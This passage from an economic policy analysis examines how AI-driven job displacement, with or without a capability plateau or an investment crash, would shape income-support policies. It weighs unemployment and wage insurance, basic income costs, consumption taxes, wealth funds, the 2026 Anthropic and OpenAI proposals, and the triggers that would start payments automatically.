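But recessions can also speed up automation. NPR describes a study by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that 88 percent of the decline in routine jobs' share of US employment between 1990 and 2017 happened in or around recessions. Lichtenberg reports a similar pattern in Briggs's study of 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, where employment fell an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment. If the same pattern held for AI, exposed occupations would lose another 8 percent of their jobs over five years in a crash that raised unemployment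 by two points.

Firms might automate less in a recession because they have less money to invest. Tight budgets could be less of an obstacle to adopting AI than to buying factory machinery, because firms can rent models and pay only for what they use. A price war among struggling AI companies would make automation even cheaper. The economist Berger doubts that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment, but he expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in the overall unemployment rate (*Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, 2026).

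Metaculus forecasters seem to worry more about continued AI progress than about a recession. Their 25th-percentile forecast for the change in employment by 2035 is −11.3 percent. It improves only to −10 percent if they assume positive economic growth, but to −5.2 percent if they assume AI stagnates. A separate Metaculus question page lists two ways a stall in AI funding could affect jobs in 2030. It could reduce them by causing a slump like the one after the dot-com bubble, or leave more of them by slowing displacement.

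The illustrative calculation can also include the risk of a crash. Suppose one plateau in four causes a crash, and the chance of severe displacement is 10 percent after a crash and 2 percent otherwise. The average chance is then the 4 percent used earlier, and more than half of it comes from the cases with a crash. If every plateau caused a crash, the chance would be 10 percent, half the 20 percent assumed without a plateau. But these figures count only jobs lost to AI, and a recession following the crash could put millions of other people out of work much sooner.

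## What income transfers each path would call for

The right support for people who lose work to AI depends on how long they will be out of work. If a plateau keeps job losses moderate, most displaced workers will need money for some months and help finding another job, which may pay less. If AI permanently lowers the demand for human labor, many people will need an income that doesn't come from wages. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) treats these as two problems that need separate safety nets.

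| Policy | Who pays | Who receives | What starts the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Employers, through payroll taxes | People laid off from covered jobs | Losing a job |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers in general, or workers through a levy | People whose new job pays less than the old one | Starting the new job |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Every adult or every resident | Nothing, because payments are permanent |
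| Public wealth fund | Whoever supplies the first assets, such as the government or AI companies | Every citizen | The fund's earnings |
| Capital accounts | The government, and possibly AI companies through gifts of shares | Account holders | A withdrawal, for example to pay for training |

### Insurance and training for people between jobs

US unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a laid-off worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). Someone who earned $60,000 a year would receive at most about $15,000. The program already exists, and nobody has to prove that AI caused the job loss. But if finding work takes eight months, as the median respondent to the Morning Consult survey expected, benefits run out two months before the search ends. If it takes 16 months,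 they run out ten months before.

Longer benefits would close the gap but might weaken the incentive to find work. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end, but Anthropic (2026) cites studies of the 2008 recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. Both findings can be true. When there are few vacancies, searching harder mostly changes who gets a job rather than how many people do, so longer benefits do less harm when people need them most.

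Wage insurance rewards people for going back to work. Under a US program for workers displaced by foreign trade, people aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. The program has not covered anyone who lost a job after June 2022, because its authorization lapsed.

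Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years, not counting the insurance payments. Lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue covered the program's cost. Cheng and Schaal (2026) put the increase in the probability of employment at 8 to 17 percent in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*. However, Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The US results also come from older workers in a fairly small program. If millions of people were looking for work at once, some of those who found jobs faster might take them from others.

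Wage insurance would be cheap even on a large scale. Briggs forecasts 15 million displaced workers over a decade, or 1.5 million a year. If each received $5,000 a year for two years, the program would pay three million people at a time and cost $15 billion a year before any savings.

Retraining has a weaker record. Dynan and colleagues describe mixed results from US government programs, with large and lasting gains in only a few cases. The best programs screen applicants, teach skills that local employers need, and help participants with problems outside the classroom. Training and other help for workers displaced by trade raised their earnings over the following decade, but the yearly gain had faded by the end. Tawil adds that technical and health courses seem to raise wages more than sales or service courses, but technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

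Governments can also pay firms to keep workers. Germany subsidizes shorter hours during a slump, and Cheng and Schaal credit this with preventing a rise in unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. The subsidy makes sense if AI investment crashes, because demand for the same workers may return, but not if AI automates their jobs, because it would pay them to wait for work that is not coming back.

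None of these programs does much for the young workers who seem to have fared worst so far. Someone who never got a first job has no former wage to insure. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for new entrants who can show they have looked for work without success, but only once unemployment is around 10 percent. The hiring shortfall among young people in exposed occupations appeared while unemployment was less than half that.

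### What an income for everyone would cost

A basic income of $1,000 a month for 265 million US adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. The population figure is about right. A labor force of 170 million and a participation rate of 62.6 percent imply about 272 million people aged 16 and over outside institutions and the military. Subtracting the eight or nine million who are 16 or 17 leaves about 263 million adults.

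The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion for fiscal 2026. The American Action Forum gives CBO's revenue projection as $5.6 trillion, which implies federal spending of about $7.5 trillion.

| Program | Cost per year | Compared with federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 for each of 5 million displaced workers | $150 billion | 2 percent |
| $30,000 for each of 34 million displaced workers (20 percent of the labor force) | $1 trillion | 14 percent |
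| $12,000 for each of 265 million adults | $3.2 trillion | 42 percent |
| $15,000 for every resident | More than $5 trillion | More than two thirds |

The basic income costs 21 times as much as the program for five million displaced workers, yet gives each of those workers less than half as much. Even if AI displaced a fifth of the labor force, targeted payments would cost about a third as much as the basic income. A basic income makes more sense if the government can no longer tell who has lost work to AI, or if low pay is a bigger problem than unemployment.

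Taxpayers would lose less than the $3.2 trillion cost, because most of them would also receive the payment. Consumer spending is roughly two thirds of US output, so a 15 percent tax on all of it would cover the cost. An adult who spent $80,000 a year would pay $12,000 in tax and receive $12,000 back. People who spent less would gain at the expense of those who spent more. Exempting food or rent would require a higher rate.

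Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would also save money, but it would often leave the people who need help most worse off. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that a basic income would give a far larger share of total spending to childless, working-age people without disabilities than current programs do. Past cash payments reduced work by modest to moderate amounts, but many of those payments were small or made long ago, so the effect of a large, permanent payment is uncertain. Governments would worry less about people choosing not to work if there were too few jobs.

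Many Americans would rather have work than an unconditional payment. In a survey of 12,000 people that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39 percent said the best response to near-total automation would be a guaranteed public job, and 31 percent preferred a monthly payment to every adult. In the 1930s, two US public jobs programs each employed about three million people out of a labor force of 50 million. Construction now needs more skill and equipment than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead. The government would have to organize and supervise the work as well as pay for it.

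### Raising money when wages shrink

According to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor. If wages become a smaller part of national income, the government therefore collects a smaller share of that income, though not necessarily less money.

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent and output rises by 32 percent. If the government kept taxing labor income at its current average rate and all other revenue grew in line with capital income, revenue would fall from 17.5 to 15.9 percent of GDP but rise by 20 percent in dollars, or about $1.1 trillion in an economy of today's size. Paying $30,000 to each additional unemployed person would cost about $410 billion. The added revenue would cover that, but only about a third of the cost of a basic income. Even the unemployment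 payments would require new taxes if other public spending grew as fast as the economy, as much of it has in the past.

Dynan and colleagues find a similar loss of potential revenue. In their most severe scenario, faster growth lowers federal debt after 30 years by 49 percent of GDP if all the extra income goes to owners of capital. If workers shared in it, the reduction would be 94 percent of GDP, because the government taxes labor more heavily than capital.

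Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation from wages to consumption. In the technical version of their work, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), they show that a constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at this rate:

t / (1 + t)

A 25 percent consumption tax works like a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. It reaches people who live off capital, but unlike a yearly tax on capital income, it doesn't reduce the reward for new saving and investment.

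One objection to a consumption tax is that poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax falls harder on them unless transfers return the money. Another is that rich owners can postpone paying it by not spending. If they reinvested most of their gains in data centers, consumption, and with it the tax base, would grow much more slowly than output.

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to AI. They accept taxes on chatbot subscriptions and on the tokens that models process, as long as only consumers pay them. They reject taxes on robots and computing power for now, comparing them to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Some supporters of such taxes want them to reduce investment, because their aim is to slow AI down. Korinek and Lockwood also accept that a tax on labor-replacing machines can steer firms toward technology that makes workers more productive,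 though this stops working once labor has lost most of its value. They would tax AI capital directly only in a distant future in which AI systems run businesses and reinvest the proceeds with little benefit to people.

Taxes on AI companies could not pay for a basic income today. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year. A 10 percent levy on that revenue would raise $6.8 billion, enough to pay $30,000 each to about 227,000 people but only 0.2 percent of the cost of the basic income. A tax on profits would have raised nothing from Anthropic that quarter because it made a loss. Profit taxes would bring in much more if a few companies came to dominate a far larger AI market. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing profits above the return investors need, since this does not discourage investment, but tax authorities find it hard to separate those profits from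 a reward for taking risks.

### Giving people a share of the capital

Autor and Thompson prefer "universal basic capital", a stake in productive assets that everyone receives at birth, to a basic income. Recipients would own their stake, while a basic income depends on each new government continuing to pay it. The stakes would have to be large, carry voting rights and be hard for wealthy buyers to accumulate. Autor and Thompson calculate that if only recent and future generations received them, ownership would take decades to spread, so they want trials to begin now.

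Public wealth funds work similarly, except that the government holds the assets and can pay out the returns. To pay every adult $1,000 a month from a 4 percent yearly return, a fund would need about $80 trillion. That is roughly 70 percent of all US capital by the ratio in Korinek and colleagues' model. A $1 trillion fund would pay each adult about $150 a year.

Korinek and Lockwood regard such funds as insurance because they earn modest returns if AI stalls and high ones if it transforms the economy. The protection may be weaker than that suggests. In the extreme scenario, total capital income rises by 81 percent, but the amount of capital also grows by about 55 percent, so each dollar invested beforehand earns only about 17 percent more. A fund could gain much more by buying shares in successful AI companies, but it would also lose more if a plateau caused those shares to crash. A broad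 fund is safer but insures less against lost wages.

Individual accounts also grow slowly. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $5,000 becomes about $5,500 after two years and $13,300 after 20, so accounts opened in 2027 would barely help someone displaced in 2029.

### What companies and politicians proposed in 2026

Anthropic's framework, published in June, ties policies to the unemployment rate. Associated Press' *Anthropic AI Disruptions* (2026) reports that the rate was 4.3 percent at the time.

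| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Capital accounts for all, wage insurance, training, tax credits for firms that retain workers |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules that slow displacement at all firms |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with basic income, wealth funds and new taxes as options to study |

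Anthropic is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the highest level. It lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, without naming rates, and says it is willing to pay its "fair share". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Anthropic also promised $200 million for research on economic policy.

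In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a public wealth fund and safety-net programs that respond quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports. Tech Policy Press criticizes the fund's mechanisms as vague. The missing tax rates matter because both companies would benefit if the public came to accept rapid automation, and a promise to share the gains commits them to little without a stated amount.

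Politicians have proposed many of the same measures. Brookings describes ideas from elected officials, candidates, scholars and business figures, including more generous unemployment insurance, taxes on AI tokens, public wealth funds and broader share ownership. The federal government has already created capital accounts for newborns, which Anthropic wants to extend to all working-age adults. Campaigners in California have proposed taxing billionaires 5 percent of their wealth over five years. Dynan and colleagues note that a federal wealth tax might be unconstitutional.

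### Payments that start automatically

A government can pass a law now that takes effect only if the labor market deteriorates, so that it doesn't pay for job losses that never happen. Under a 1970 program, the United States already extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic warns that the program's triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. OpenAI proposes a version that would start when "displacement metrics exceed pre-defined thresholds", but according to a *Policy Analysis* of the proposal, OpenAI does not define the metrics or the thresholds.

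The choice of indicator could change the start date of income transfers by years. The table gives estimates of when three possible triggers would be met in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, assuming unemployment and the labor share both move in step with the share of tasks done with AI.

| Trigger | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 10 percent | Not before 2030 | Mid-2029 |
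| Unemployment rises by one percentage point | Not before 2030 | Late summer 2027 |
| Labor share falls by two percentage points | End of 2028 | Autumn 2027 |

By the time unemployment reached 10 percent, nearly ten million more people would be out of work than in mid-2026. The real dates would probably be later, because firms leave positions empty before they lay people off. A one-point rise in unemployment would give a much earlier warning, but ordinary recessions would cause one too. That makes it an acceptable trigger for longer unemployment benefits, which people need in any recession, but not for a permanent basic income.

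The unemployment rate also wouldn't capture the harm if cognitive workers' pay collapsed but few people lost work, as happens in one version of the extreme scenario. Anthropic recognizes this problem and recommends also tracking wages, labor force participation, underemployment and the labor share, but keeps unemployment as the main trigger.

The labor share would show falling pay, but it is a poor warning sign on its own because it also moves with the business cycle and statisticians later revise the national accounts used to estimate it. Waiting a year to confirm a two-point fall would delay help in the substantial scenario until the end of 2029.

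A workable design could use different triggers for temporary and permanent help. A quick rise in unemployment would extend unemployment benefits until the job market recovered. Permanent payments would require a lasting fall in labor's share of income or in typical wages while output kept growing. The growth condition would help distinguish automation from a normal recession, in which output falls. But it would also keep permanent payments from starting if automation coincided with a financial crash, so legislators would still need the power to act themselves.

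### Whether to prepare before the losses appear

In July, more than 200 economists and prominent figures in AI urged early action, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Acemoglu, though skeptical about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim that 10 percent displacement within a decade is likely. The practical reason to start early is that governments build payment systems slowly. During the pandemic, many US states took months to deliver emergency benefits through outdated computer systems, which also paid out billions of dollars improperly. Anthropic adds that capital accounts must start before disruption is visible to have time to grow.

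The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against special programs because nobody knows which workers will need help. A program for young programmers might leave out middle-aged managers who lose their jobs instead. The article recommends preparing unemployment insurance and other existing programs for any shock. Permanent programs would also start costing money immediately. Five years of the basic income would cost $16 trillion even if AI displaced hardly anyone, and the taxes and payments could discourage work while employers still needed staff.

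Much of this disagreement disappears if governments treat building a system that can make payments as a separate decision from making them. Suppose a modern benefits system costs $5 billion, and without it ten million displaced workers would each wait two years for payments of $30,000 a year, a total of $600 billion. If money that arrives on time is worth 25 percent more to them than money that arrives late, the system is worth $150 billion in a severe case. Its expected value is $30 billion with the 20 percent chance of severe displacement assumed earlier for continued progress. With the 4 percent chance assumed for a plateau, it is $6 billion, still $1 billion more than the system costs.

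These numbers are invented, but they show why a plateau affects the two kinds of preparation differently. Good evidence of a plateau would greatly weaken the case for paying a basic income in advance, but would do little to weaken the case for a system that can pay people quickly, which would also be useful in a pandemic or an ordinary recession.

Capital ownership is harder to postpone because assets take time to grow, however quickly the accounts are set up. A government could start with small, diversified accounts and add to them if labor's share of income fell. The accounts would still be worth something if AI stalled, but they would be too small to replace wages if it kept advancing.

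### What remains worthwhile under a plateau

Better unemployment insurance is the strongest candidate among income transfers. Several percent of workers could still lose their jobs as firms adopt existing AI, and if a plateau caused a crash, many more people would claim benefits at once. Automatically lengthening the benefit period in a downturn would help in both cases.

Wage insurance also suits a plateau, because most displaced workers could find other jobs but many would earn less. Autor and Thompson would add it to unemployment insurance for anyone laid off through no fault of their own. No one would then have to prove that AI caused a particular job loss, which Dynan and colleagues expect to be especially difficult. The mixed evidence from abroad is a reason to test wage insurance on younger workers and other occupations before making it permanent. Tawil recommends pilots of both wage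 insurance and short training courses.

Making licensed occupations easier to enter would help people move without a large new transfer. About 24 percent of US workers hold a license or certificate. Anthropic proposes federal money for states that recognize each other's licenses or shorten the path to qualifying. This would most help displaced workers who could do a similar job in another state but would first have to requalify.

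Governments also need better data to learn which path they are on. The Census Bureau asks firms in its main survey whether they use AI, but Tawil points out that the yes-or-no answers don't cover how or how much they use it. By linking data on AI use to payroll and hiring records, governments could detect any staff cuts at heavy users well before the national unemployment rate moves. They could also see whether AI was still displacing workers after its capabilities plateaued, which they couldn't learn from AI test scores alone.
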